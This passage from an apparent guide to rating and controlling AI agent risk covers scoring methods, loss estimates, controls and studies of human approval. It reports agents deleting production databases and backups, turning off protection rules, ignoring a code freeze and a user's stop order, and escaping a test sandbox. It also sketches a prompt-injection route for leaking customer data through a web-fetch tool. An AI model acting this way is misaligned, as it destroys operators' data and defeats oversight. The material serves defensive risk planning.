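Backups can fail in a similar way. The agent's command also removed the link to PocketOS's backups, so they appeared unavailable. Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, and it eventually recovered the data. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises testing recovery by deliberately causing failures instead of relying on a diagram of the system. Such a test might have shown that one command affected both the database and the customer's view of its backups.

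Reversible harm can still be expensive. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), reports a 30-hour outage. A company that lost $5,000 for each hour offline would lose $150,000 in an outage of that length, even if it recovered every record. The entry's AI-generated summary also mentions significant data loss, but Abdelwahab reports that the customer got all its data back. The impact estimate should include recovery time as well as any permanent loss.

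### Why a read-only agent can do serious harm

Removing every tool that lets an agent change something prevents wrongful refunds and deleted records, but it doesn't prevent disclosure, which is often impossible to reverse.

Suppose a read-only version of the support agent can open every customer's record and fetch web pages. An attacker could get it to request a page from the attacker's website with a customer's name and address in the URL, then read those details in the website's log. The agent would have disclosed the data through a tool the company had classified as read-only, even though it had no email tool.

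An agent can also disclose information in its answers, such as by telling one customer about another's order. It may read a password or key that lets it, or somebody who sees its output, make changes elsewhere. OpenAI notes that a remotely hosted model may receive the agent's prompts and tool results, so a company that runs an agent on its own computers may still send data to its model supplier. Even if that transfer is authorised, it belongs on the map of where the data can go.

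If notifying and compensating each customer cost the shop $10, a leak of all 200,000 records would cost $2 million. The read-only agent could therefore do slightly more financial harm than the faulty refund loop would in 8 hours.

An agent that can't read sensitive data may also have a large blast radius if it can approve other people's access. Parisel calls this gatekeeping. For example, an agent that handles requests from new employees might be unable to open the customer database but able to give the wrong person access to it. A company that rates agents only by the data they can open would miss this risk.

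### Harm to other organisations

When PocketOS lost its database, car rental businesses lost their bookings, although they hadn't chosen the agent or given it access. A company's map of what an agent could harm should therefore include, besides its own systems, the customers, suppliers and strangers who depend on those systems or receive the agent's messages.

People outside the company may also learn about the harm much later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after its model submitted it and nine days after the company discovered it. The spam filter had kept the tip from affecting the investigation. If it had reached a detective, the police might have spent those 81 days following a false lead that only Anthropic could identify.

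Some of this harm is hard to put a price on. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the police said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families". The operator may also have to spend time dealing with the people affected. Anthropic notified every US government agency involved in its disclosed cases and briefed the White House. A register entry can describe such effects in words next to the financial estimate.

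Legal responsibility is less certain. OpenAI says the deployer remains responsible. That is a sensible assumption for a company planning its controls, but OpenAI benefits if customers accept responsibility, and its position doesn't settle what a court would decide. The Canadian ruling against Air Canada also held the deployer responsible, but for information that a chatbot gave to the airline's own customer. It offers less guidance on an agent that uses a tool to change a stranger's records, as in the case of the gym waiting list.

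Responsibility may also be divided between the supplier and the company using the agent. Where a supplier operates the platform, OpenAI generally makes it responsible for securing the service and keeping different customers' data separate. The company remains responsible for what the agent can access, who may use it and which actions need approval. This division can be hard to apply in practice. At PocketOS, both the company's forgotten token and the design of Railway's service contributed to the loss.

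A rental business would probably claim against PocketOS first, because it was PocketOS's customer. PocketOS might then try to recover some of the money from its suppliers, but it couldn't count on doing so. A company in that position should enter the full claim in its impact estimate and list any possible recovery separately.

For the leak in setup C, the shop could enter $2 million for notifying and compensating its customers, then ask a lawyer for a range covering further claims and possible fines. If the lawyer can't give a range, the shop should record the legal cost as unknown, because leaving it out would make the total look complete.

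## How should likelihood and harm be combined into a rating?

The shop now has estimates of how often its support agent might cause serious harm and how much that harm might cost. It needs to combine them into a rating for the exposure field in its risk register. Companies commonly use a scoring grid, a formula or a monetary estimate, and these methods can rank the same risks differently.

In one scenario for setup A, the agent drafts a reply promising a customer $5,000, and a hurried employee sends it. If the agent writes 1.825 harmful drafts a year and employees miss one in ten, this happens 0.1825 times a year, or about once every five and a half years. Setup A leaves this loss possible, although it isn't uncontrolled autonomous execution. In a scenario for setup C, by comparison, the agent issues mistaken refunds for eight hours and the shop loses $1.92 million. The example assumes this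 happens 0.365 times a year, the low end of the shop's range.

### The five-by-five grid

On a five-by-five grid, somebody scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. The shop might define its scores like this:

| Score | Likelihood (events per year) | Impact (cost per event) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.01 | Under $1,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 1 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
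| 4 | 1 to 10 | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 5 | Over 10 | Over $1 million |

If the shop treats scores up to 4 as low, 5 to 12 as medium and 15 or more as high, the mistaken promise in setup A is medium (3 × 2 = 6) and the refund loop in setup C is high (3 × 5 = 15). That order is sensible, and people in a meeting could agree on it in a few minutes.

The grid works less well for frequent nuisances and rare disasters, because it can give both the same score. If the agent grants a $150 refund against the shop's policy 20 times a year, the score is 5 × 1 = 5. If it leaks every customer's record once in 200 years, at a cost of $2 million, the score is 1 × 5 = 5. The refunds cost $3,000 a year, which the shop might hardly notice. The leak costs an average of $10,000 a year, but a single leak could put the shop out of business.

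The grid can also put risks in the wrong order. The mistaken promise scores 6 and the leak scores 5, although the leak costs about 11 times as much in an average year. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) calls this risk inversion and gives an example by the risk analyst Anthony Cox and colleagues, based on a US military standard. One fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both probably get the top frequency rating, so the ten-pound spill ranks higher, even though the one-ounce spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week.

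The shop's grid has the same weakness because its top likelihood score has no upper limit, so 20 wrongful refunds a year and 2,000 both score 5. Krisper warns that grids can give results worse than random when frequent events tend to be small and rare ones large, and an agent's mistakes may well follow that pattern.

Labels such as "rare" and "frequent" are also ambiguous. A serious action in setup C might happen in one case out of 100,000, which sounds "rare", but the same rate is 3.65 times a year, which sounds "frequent". A grid should therefore state its likelihoods per year, as the shop's does.

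### AIVSS: a vulnerability score for agents

OWASP, the software security non-profit, has developed a formula specifically for agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced the current version on 19 March. *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) said version 1.0 would follow in 2026, but it had not appeared by early December.

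AIVSS starts with a conventional score for a software flaw, from 0 to 10, under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how badly that would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system and any systems beyond it.

The assessor then scores ten characteristics of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1. The table applies OWASP's criteria to the support agent, though another assessor could reasonably score several rows differently.

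| Factor | Setup A | Setup C | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0 | 1 | A person sends every draft in A |
| Tools | 0 | 0.5 | C can send email, issue refunds and change accounts |
| Natural language | 0.5 | 1 | In C, a customer's words can lead directly to an action |
| Context | 0.5 | 1 | C can draw on every record |
| Non-determinism (varying behaviour) | 0.5 | 1 | Nobody filters the results in C |
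| Opacity | 0.5 | 0.5 | None; both have partial logs |
| Persistence | 0.5 | 1 | C can write account notes that it reads later |
| Changing identity | 0 | 0 | None; both use one service account |
| Other agents | 0 | 0.5 | Fraud and warehouse agents rely on C's notes |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 | None |
| **Factor sum** | **2.5** | **6.5** | |

Two equations turn these figures into a score:

*Agentic uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier*

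*AIVSS = (CVSS base score + agentic uplift) × mitigation factor*

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has demonstrated an attack, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP recommends 0.97 by default because a demonstrated prompt injection is ordinary text that an attacker can easily reuse. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones. The final score is rounded to one decimal place.

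Suppose the support agent has a flaw that lets an outsider's email influence it. The flaw has a base score of 6.0, which is 4.0 below the maximum of 10, and the shop has no effective mitigation. In setup C, the uplift is 4.0 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 2.522, so the final score is 8.5. In setup A, the uplift is 0.97, so the final score is 7.0. Both scores are in the "High" range, 7.0 to 8.9.

The agent's characteristics add part of the difference between the base score and the maximum. OWASP reasons that a database flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but worse in an agent that could read the data and email it to a competitor. Only the mitigation factor can bring the result below the base score.

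Using the same base score for both setups shows the effect of the ten factors, but that score is probably too high for setup A, because OWASP tells assessors to consider every system the agent can reach. One OWASP example, in which someone gradually manipulates an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers, has a base score of only 2.1. With that base, setup A would score 4.0, at the bottom of "Medium".

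The formula also clusters scores near the top of the scale. OWASP's ten worked examples have base scores from 2.1 to 9.4, spread across all four severity bands. After the uplift, the scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven rated "Critical" and three "High". A company that scored its agents this way could end up with a long list of urgent problems and little basis for deciding which to address first.

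The size of the uplift helps in deciding what to fix. When it is much larger than the base score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory instead of concentrating on the original flaw. The manipulated assistant has a base score of 2.1 and an uplift of 5.0, so fixing the flaw alone would do little to reduce the risk.

### Why AIVSS doesn't measure business loss

AIVSS rates the severity of a vulnerability. The shop could raise its refund limit from $200 to $2,000 and its caseload from 1,000 to 10,000 a day without changing any of the ten factors. Its possible losses would be far larger, but its AIVSS score could stay at 8.5.

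Some agent risks don't involve a vulnerability of the usual kind. When the invoice agent renewed a software subscription, it used a valid login to do something the service allowed. An assessor could perhaps score the excess permission as a flaw, but the score wouldn't include the price of the contract.

Westcott (2026) argues in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks* that AIVSS also depends on a published CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws. That seems too strict, since OWASP calculates base scores for invented scenarios with no catalogue entry. Westcott's concern about keeping scores current is more persuasive. OpenAI's coding tool Codex had 555 releases between January and mid-July 2026. If 3% of them changed the risk, a company would have had to rescore the same vulnerability at least 15 times. The 3% is an assumption, and Westcott works for Spektion, which sells a competing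 approach based on watching how software behaves. But even a few reassessments a year would be a lot of work for a company with hundreds of agents.

Scores also depend on the version of the formula. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh et al., 2026) used version 0.5 to rate 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments. That version averaged the base score and the factor sum before applying the multipliers. One threat, in which an attacker plants misleading text before the agent prepares a payment, had a base score of 8.3 and a factor sum of 6.5, which produced a final score of 7.2, or "High". Version 0.8 gives 9.4, or "Critical", for the same numbers.

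Version 0.5 would give the support agent (base score 6.0) a score of 4.1 in setup A and 6.1 in setup C, both "Medium". A company that switched versions could report a sharp rise in risk even though its agents had not changed, so the register should record the version next to the score.

### A formula with a separate score for tools

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula for banks and other financial institutions that want to sort their agents into three tiers:

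*Risk score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score*

Impact runs from 1 to 10, and autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Each tool adds 0.5 to the tool score if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads from an outside service, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes and 5 if it makes irreversible ones. The tool score is capped at 20, so the highest possible risk score is 38. Tier 1, the riskiest, starts at 28.5, and Tier 2 starts at 15.2.

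In setup A, the shop might choose an impact of 3 and an autonomy of 1. Reading a record adds 0.5 to the tool score and drafting a reply adds 2.5. The risk score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.0, which is well inside Tier 3.

In setup C, an impact of 8 and an autonomy of 5 would be reasonable. Reading records adds 0.5 to the tool score, changing accounts adds 2.5, and sending email and issuing refunds add 5 each, for a total of 13. The risk score is 0.6 × (8 × 5) + 0.4 × 13 = 29.2, which is Tier 1. If the shop chose an impact of 7, the score would be 26.2 and the agent would drop to Tier 2, so a one-point disagreement about impact could determine how much testing the agent gets.

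The formula separates the setups more clearly than AIVSS does, and the cap prevents a harmless agent from looking dangerous just because it has many tools. Narayanan and Nagaraj include an agent with 60 tools that can only search documents and logs. It scores 9.2 with the cap and the weighting, and would score 32 without them.

The number of tools alone can raise some agents' tiers, although they say it never can. An agent with an impact of 8 and an autonomy of 5 would be in Tier 2 with 22 read-only internal tools and in Tier 1 with 23. Their claim is true for an agent with little impact or autonomy, because the tool score can add at most 8 points, fewer than Tier 2 requires.

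More seriously, the formula scores each tool separately. An agent that can read every customer's record and fetch web pages could leak the whole database, but those two tools add only 0.6 to its final score. The person choosing the impact score would have to notice the combination. Multiplying impact by autonomy also has the grid's weakness. An agent that could do catastrophic harm but needs approval for everything gets 10 × 1, the same score as an autonomous agent with an impact of 2.

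The evidence for the formula is a simulation with 17 invented agents. It shows that the calculations work as designed, including the treatment of the agent with 60 tools, but it can't show that agents with higher scores cause larger losses. The researchers chose the weights and cut-offs themselves, and say companies should adjust the cap to their own operational data.

### Expected loss in money

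The expected yearly loss is the number of events per year multiplied by the cost of each. In setup A, it is 0.1825 × $5,000, or about $913. In setup C, it is 0.365 × $1.92 million, or $700,800.

| Method | Setup A | Setup C |
|---|---|---|
| Five-by-five grid | 6 (medium) | 15 (high) |
| AIVSS v0.8, same base score | 7.0 (High) | 8.5 (High) |
| Recursive Governance | 3.0 (Tier 3) | 29.2 (Tier 1) |
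| Expected yearly loss | $913 | $700,800 |

All four methods rank setup C first, but the gap between the two setups varies greatly by method. In the money estimate, setup C costs nearly 770 times as much as the other setup. The AIVSS labels suggest that the shop could treat both with similar urgency, although AIVSS rates the email flaw, not these particular losses.

Unlike scores, estimates of expected loss in money can be compared with the price of a control. A company can also add these estimates together when it combines registers from several departments. Adding a grid score of 6 to one of 15 would be meaningless, and OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores.

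The main weakness of an expected loss is that it doesn't show how bad the worst years can be. If the refund loops happen independently, the shop has none in about 69% of years, one loop in 25% and two or more in 5%. Its expected loss is $700,800 a year, but its actual loss in any year is either zero or a multiple of $1.92 million.

Suppose instead that the agent issued 3,504 separate wrongful $200 refunds every year. The expected loss would also be $700,800, but the shop would lose about that much each year and could include it in its prices. A shop with $1 million in the bank might cover the steady refunds for years but fail after a single loop.

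Quinn and colleagues therefore distinguish the loss from one event (single loss expectancy) from the average loss per year (annualized loss expectancy). A register that records both would show why the loop is more dangerous than the steady refunds.

### Ranges and simulation

The $700,800 estimate assumes that every loop lasts eight hours, but the shop would sometimes stop one sooner. An event tree can account for this. It is a diagram of what could happen after an event, with a probability on each branch. Suppose staff are watching the payments 70% of the time, and when they are, they stop the loop within ten minutes, at a cost of $40,000. When they aren't watching, there is a two-in-three chance that somebody notices and stops it within an hour, at a cost of $240,000. Otherwise it runs for eight hours. The three outcomes then have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%.

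The shop is also unsure how often the loops start. Suppose it considers rates of 0.365 and 3.65 loops a year equally likely. A Monte Carlo simulation, one of the techniques Quinn and colleagues describe, combines these uncertainties by generating many possible years. For each year, a computer picks a rate, draws a number of loops, draws a duration for each loop and adds up the cost. After several hundred thousand repetitions, the shop can count how often the total exceeded any given amount.

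This example is simple enough to calculate directly:

| Loss in one year | Every loop lasts eight hours; 0.365 a year | Durations vary; 0.365 or 3.65 a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 36% |
| At least $240,000 | 31% | 39% |
| At least $1.92 million | 31% | 17% |
| At least $3.84 million | 5% | 3% |
| Average | $700,800 | About $538,000 |

The last column is more useful to the shop's leaders than either average. They can see that some loss is likely in a given year and that the chance of losing $1.92 million or more is roughly one in six. Plotting these chances against the size of the loss gives a loss exceedance curve, which Krisper recommends instead of a grid.

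A simulation can still leave out uncertainty. In one example from Quinn and colleagues, experts put the chance of an attack on a payroll system at 50% to 70% and the cost at $1.7 million to $2.4 million. The suggested exposure range is $1.02 million to $1.44 million, but that keeps the likelihood fixed at 60%. Varying both the likelihood and the cost gives a range of $850,000 to $1.68 million.

Assuming that events are independent can hide even more risk. Suppose that faulty model updates cause all the refund loops, and that they arrive in one year out of ten and cause an average of 3.65 loops that year if nobody fixes them. The expected loss is still $700,800 a year, but the chance of losing at least $7.68 million in a year rises from about 1 in 1,800 to about 1 in 20. A simulation of several agents on the same model should therefore draw each model fault once and apply it to all of them.

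### Are the numbers meaningful?

Critics of grids object first to multiplying the scores. The scores are ordinal, meaning they rank things without showing how far apart they are, like places in a race. Multiplying third place by second place makes no sense, and Krisper argues that the same is true of multiplying a likelihood of 3 by an impact of 2.

A company can avoid the arithmetic by using the grid as a lookup table. Its leaders decide in advance what rating each combination of likelihood and impact gets, such as rating any impact of 5 as high. That would have fixed the shop's rating of the customer data leak. It wouldn't help with events that fall in the same cell but have very different costs.

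Another solution is to add the scores. Each step on the shop's grid represents roughly a tenfold increase, so adding scores corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. The mistaken promise then scores 5 and the refund loop 8. This three-step gap implies a thousandfold difference, close to the real difference of nearly 770 times. An international safety standard for cars already adds scores on similar scales. Two risks with the same total can still differ greatly, especially in the open-ended top categories.

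The objection also applies to AIVSS, which treats half a point of opacity as equal to half a point of autonomy. OWASP acknowledges that the distances between final scores have no fixed meaning and advises using the severity bands. But a small change in one factor can move a score into a different band. Setup A scored 6.97 before rounding, and lowering any factor by half a point would have moved it from "High" to "Medium".

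Money estimates avoid this problem but can look more exact than they are. The $700,800 figure comes from invented percentages, so its last few digits mean nothing. Precise numbers can also make mistakes hard to notice, even in published examples. Quinn and colleagues estimate the cost of a phishing attack at $35,000 in the best case, $50,000 most likely and $80,000 in the worst case. Their formula gives a standard deviation of $7,500 and a 68% range of $45,000 to $60,000, but they report the range as $39,000 to $66,000.

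The choice of formula can matter too. Quinn and colleagues offer a simple average of the three cases and a weighted average that counts the most likely case four times. For their phishing example, the two formulas give $55,000 and $52,500, but for a refund loop that could cost $40,000, $240,000 or $1.92 million, they give about $733,000 and $487,000. Using the event tree's probabilities instead gives $268,000. A shop that reported only one of these figures would hide how much the result depends on the method.

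Defenders of quantitative methods reply that a grid score rests on the same guesses but doesn't show them. Someone who doubts the expected loss can challenge the 0.365 or the eight hours, but would find little to challenge in a score of 15. The Open FAIR standard, which Quinn and colleagues quote, compares a risk estimate to knowing that a particular roll of the dice has a 1-in-36 chance. Knowing the odds helps someone decide how much to bet, even though it doesn't predict the next roll.

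The dice comparison is generous because an agent's error rate, unlike the odds of dice, is unknown. The better reply is that estimators can check their work and improve. Quinn and colleagues recommend comparing past estimates with actual outcomes, and training people by asking whether they would bet $100 on their range. They also recommend testing which assumption changes the result most. If the shop's loop rate were ten times higher, its expected loss would be about $7 million instead of $700,000. A $50,000 control that prevented half of the loss would be worth buying at either rate, so the shop wouldn't need a better estimate to decide.

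Unvalidated weights are harder to defend. OWASP describes its lowest mitigation factor, 0.67, as provisional until companies report how well their controls work. Narayanan and Nagaraj's weights of 0.6 and 0.4 aren't based on data either. To test whether a formula ranks the riskiest agents highest, somebody would have to score many agents in advance and then see which ones caused losses. Consistent scoring and public comment can't replace that test, though supporters can argue that a shared formula at least makes assessors consider the same characteristics of every agent, and OWASP took account of more than 1,000 public comments on its earlier version.

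Different scoring systems also disagree in practice. Dutta and Moharir found that their two methods often gave the same agent different labels. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) applied four established systems to the same 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities, and its title suggests that those systems disagreed too.

### Which method for which decision

A grid of likelihood and impact scores is good enough for a first meeting about a long list of risks, where the aim is to decide which ones need more work. The company should define likelihood scores in events per year and impact scores in dollars, and examine every risk with the highest impact score, however unlikely it seems. It shouldn't use the grid to choose between two risks with similar scores.

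AIVSS can help a security team decide which flaws in its agents to fix first, and whether to repair the flaw or restrict the agent. OWASP suggests entering the scores in the risk register, but they fit best in the linked risk detail record, as evidence about the vulnerability, because a reader might mistake an 8.5 in the exposure field for a measure of business loss.

The Recursive Governance formula could help a company decide how thoroughly to test each agent before release. Until somebody validates the weights, a company should treat the tiers as a starting point and let a reviewer move an agent to a higher tier if its tools are dangerous in combination.

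Decisions about budgets, insurance and risk tolerance need loss estimates in dollars, at least for the few agents that could cause a large loss. A full simulation for an agent that only drafts replies would probably cost more than the risk it measured. The exposure field for setup C could read "About $540,000 a year on average, with a 17% chance of losing $1.92 million or more." If the shop's leaders will tolerate at most a 5% chance of losing $1 million in a year, the agent is outside the limit, even though its average loss is well below $1 million.

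## Which controls justify a lower rating?

The support agent in setup C is outside the shop's risk tolerance, so the shop needs controls and has to decide how far each one lowers the residual rating. Quinn and colleagues calculate residual risk the same way as current risk, so a control can lower it only by changing a number in the calculation, such as the chance that an attempt succeeds, the cost of each event or the time until somebody stops it. Writing "monitoring in place" in the register doesn't change any of these numbers.

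The control also has to work when the agent is mistaken or manipulated, so something outside the agent must enforce it. A limit doesn't qualify if the agent can change it with its own credentials, as the coding agent did when it switched off a project's protection rules.

Somebody must also have tested the control. Quinn and colleagues want a competent assessor to confirm that it works, and OpenAI recommends testing plausible ways to bypass it as well as normal use. To test a refund limit, for example, staff could use the agent's credentials to request refunds in a test account until the payment provider refuses, then check that the provider also refuses requests from a second copy of the agent.

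Quinn and colleagues count planned controls as well as existing ones when they estimate risk, which can make an agent look safer than it is today. A company can record the risk it expects with the planned control as the target residual risk, and lower the actual residual risk only after the control passes its test.

### What each control changes

| Control | What it mainly lowers | How it can fail |
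|---|---|---|
| Task-limited credentials | Likelihood of success; harm | The agent finds a broader credential, or the task itself needs wide access |
| Restricted destinations | Likelihood of disclosure | An approved destination passes the data on |
| Human approval | Likelihood of success | The reviewer approves out of habit or can't see the consequence |
| Spending and rate limits | Harm | The limit covers each action but not the total, or each agent but not all its copies |
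| Separation between agents | Harm | One agent trusts another's output, or they share a credential |
| Logging with alerts | Time to detection | Nobody responds, or the agent can edit the log |
| Revocation | Harm after detection | A token stays valid elsewhere, or queued work continues |
| Rollback | Harm after the event | The saved copy is out of date, or the effect is outside the company |

Some controls depend on others. The shop could let its agent send email only to the address on a customer's account, but the agent in setup C can change that address. The restriction would work only if the shop also stopped the agent from changing the address.

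The shop could also split the work between two agents, one that answers customers and one that issues refunds. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend separating agents by function and strictly controlling what passes between them. If the refund agent accepts only an order number and an amount, and checks both against the order system, a misleading note from the other agent can do less damage.

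A log doesn't reduce harm unless somebody acts on it. In the refund loop, an alert that led staff to stop the payments within ten minutes would cut the cost of a loop from $1.92 million to $40,000, and the expected yearly loss from $700,800 to $14,600. But if staff failed to respond to one alert in ten, the expected yearly loss would be about $83,000, mostly from the loops that still ran for eight hours.

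Drills can show how quickly an agent's access can be revoked, and OpenAI recommends holding them before giving an agent broad autonomy. The useful measurement is the time between the order to stop the agent and the last payment that goes through. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency have listed ten voluntary practices for incidents involving rogue agents, from preparation to recovery and reporting.

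### The support agent with a refund limit

Suppose the shop's payment provider refuses to pay more than $10,000 a day in refunds from the agent. A loop that issues twenty $200 refunds a minute would reach the limit in two and a half minutes. Loops would still start 0.365 times a year, but each would cost $10,000 instead of $1.92 million.

| Scenario | Expected yearly loss before | Expected yearly loss with the limit |
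|---|---|---|
| Refund loop | 0.365 × $1.92 million = $700,800 | 0.365 × $10,000 = $3,650 |
| Leak of all customer records | 0.005 × $2 million = $10,000 | $10,000 |

The limit does not reduce the risk of disclosed records. If we still assume one full leak in 200 years, the leak is now the larger of the two risks, and a single lower rating for "the support agent" would hide this.

The $3,650 figure also assumes that the limit always works. If it failed in one loop out of 100, the expected loss would be about $10,600, nearly three times as much. If the limit reset at midnight, a loop that started in the evening could use two days' allowance and cost $20,000. A limit on spending in any 24-hour period would prevent that. The shop would still need an alert, because a fault that nobody noticed for 72 days could cost $720,000 at $10,000 a day.

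Quinn and colleagues point out that controls can create risks. If the agent gets stuck in a loop and uses up its refund limit, customers who are owed refunds have to wait. A $10,000 limit leaves some room if the agent normally refunds $6,000 a day, but refunds might exceed it during a busy week after a faulty delivery.

For the wider range from the shop's simulation, the average loss also falls, from about $538,000 a year to about $20,000. The shop would now need 100 loops in a year to lose $1 million, so the refund entry is well within the shop's tolerance of a 5% chance of such a loss.

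Reducing the leak requires a different control. The customer database could release only the record of the customer whose case is open. The ticketing system, not the agent, would determine which customer that is. At 1,000 cases a day, the agent would then need at least 200 days to expose all 200,000 records, giving the shop much more time to notice. The shop should test this restriction before it changes the leak entry.

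### Why written instructions earn little credit

An instruction such as "never refund more than $200" can make an agent less likely to attempt a larger refund, but it can't prevent one. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" and relies on separate controls for containment. Replit's agent deleted a database during a code freeze that existed only as an instruction.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Both instructions failed, so counting them as two controls would have been a mistake.

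A company could run the same tests with and without an instruction, and lower the estimated chance of an attempt by the difference. But the result would apply only to that model in situations like those tested. The company shouldn't lower its estimate of the maximum harm, because instructions don't reduce the damage the agent's access makes possible. Instructions are still worth writing because they define the authorised task.

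### How well people review repeated requests

The evidence suggests that human approval is often not a strong control. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests.

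Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company therefore had an interest in the comparison, and the testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects. Willison, a software developer, accepts that the automated check is better than constant approval requests but points out that it missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

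Adding a person to the automated check would have helped very little in this experiment. The check missed 116 commands, and testers refused only six of them. If the check and the testers had failed independently, testers would have refused about 16. A company that multiplies the failure rates of two controls may therefore underestimate the remaining risk, because both controls can miss the same cases.

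Reviewers also need to see what an action will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what the file contains.

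They tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 unpaid volunteers, who made 960 decisions. Each version had 120 harmful requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
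| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Whether organising that information around the consequence also helped is less certain, because the adjusted difference between the last two versions could plausibly be zero. Even with the best version, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests.

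Yan studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an imaginary agent's day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who decided on every action approved these seven 40.3% of the time. Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions that came back to them for a decision. A "never" rule can enforce a limit, but the protection from an "ask" rule depends on how the person answers.

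These percentages aren't directly comparable. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful, while Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command among routine ones. People may be less alert when harmful requests are rare, and such requests would be rare at the shop. Some of Yan's out-of-task actions were also fairly harmless, such as calling an airport to confirm a flight.

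Human review might work better if people receive fewer requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft as arguing that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that sending more actions for review can produce a worse outcome, though it didn't test this on people. Anthropic found that its users rejected 39% of an agent's proposed plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. This may be because people consider an occasional larger decision more carefully, but plans may also give them more to disagree with.

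Poor approval requests can also lead people to stop reviewing actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make the action's effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether an action is recoverable, and warns against treating repeated approval as evidence that the user wants the same decision in future.

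Reviewing the shop's 1,000 daily requests at 33 seconds each would take about nine hours a day. If reviewers caught 45% of harmful actions, as reviewers did when given a short description, the 3.65 serious actions a year would fall to about 2.0. If they caught 13.6%, there would still be about 3.2. The shop should use the lower catch rate until it has measured its own reviewers with harmless test requests. It could require approval only for changes to account details and unusually large refunds, and rely on the spending limit for routine refunds.

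### Should agents do consequential work?

The six cyber agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but OpenAI's guide allows agents to do consequential work if enforced limits contain the harm. A company that follows the agencies might reject the support agent, while one that follows OpenAI might approve it with a refund limit and restricted access to records.

The agencies doubt that a company can know its controls are sufficient. They warn that agents may behave differently during tests, that small changes can alter test results, and that existing tests only partly reflect real use. Until methods and standards mature, they want companies to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. They also suggest that companies consider simplifying or dropping a repetitive process instead of giving it to an agent.

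The intrusion into Hugging Face supports their caution. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the agents reached the internet partly through a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI was hosting. Even thorough testing of a barrier can miss such a flaw. But the agency notes that the agents were in a test with reduced safeguards, which didn't reflect normal deployment.

OpenAI proposes controls that still work when the agent is mistaken or misaligned. If the payment provider refuses any refund after the 50th, the shop doesn't need to predict why the agent requested it. OpenAI also argues that staff may turn to tools with less oversight if controls make legitimate work difficult, and that companies can expand an agent's access as they gather evidence that its limits work. OpenAI sells agents, so it benefits if companies accept this argument. The agencies, on the other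 hand, don't bear the losses when companies decide not to automate work.

The positions are closer in practice than those summaries suggest. The agencies recommend human approval for high-impact actions, which implies that they expect agents to take some. OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent sends money, changes records or contacts customers, so it wouldn't endorse setup C as first described either. In July, the Australian agency advised starting with lower-risk uses and giving agents more autonomy as assurance improves. In August, ASD repeated the low-risk limit in advice to individuals.

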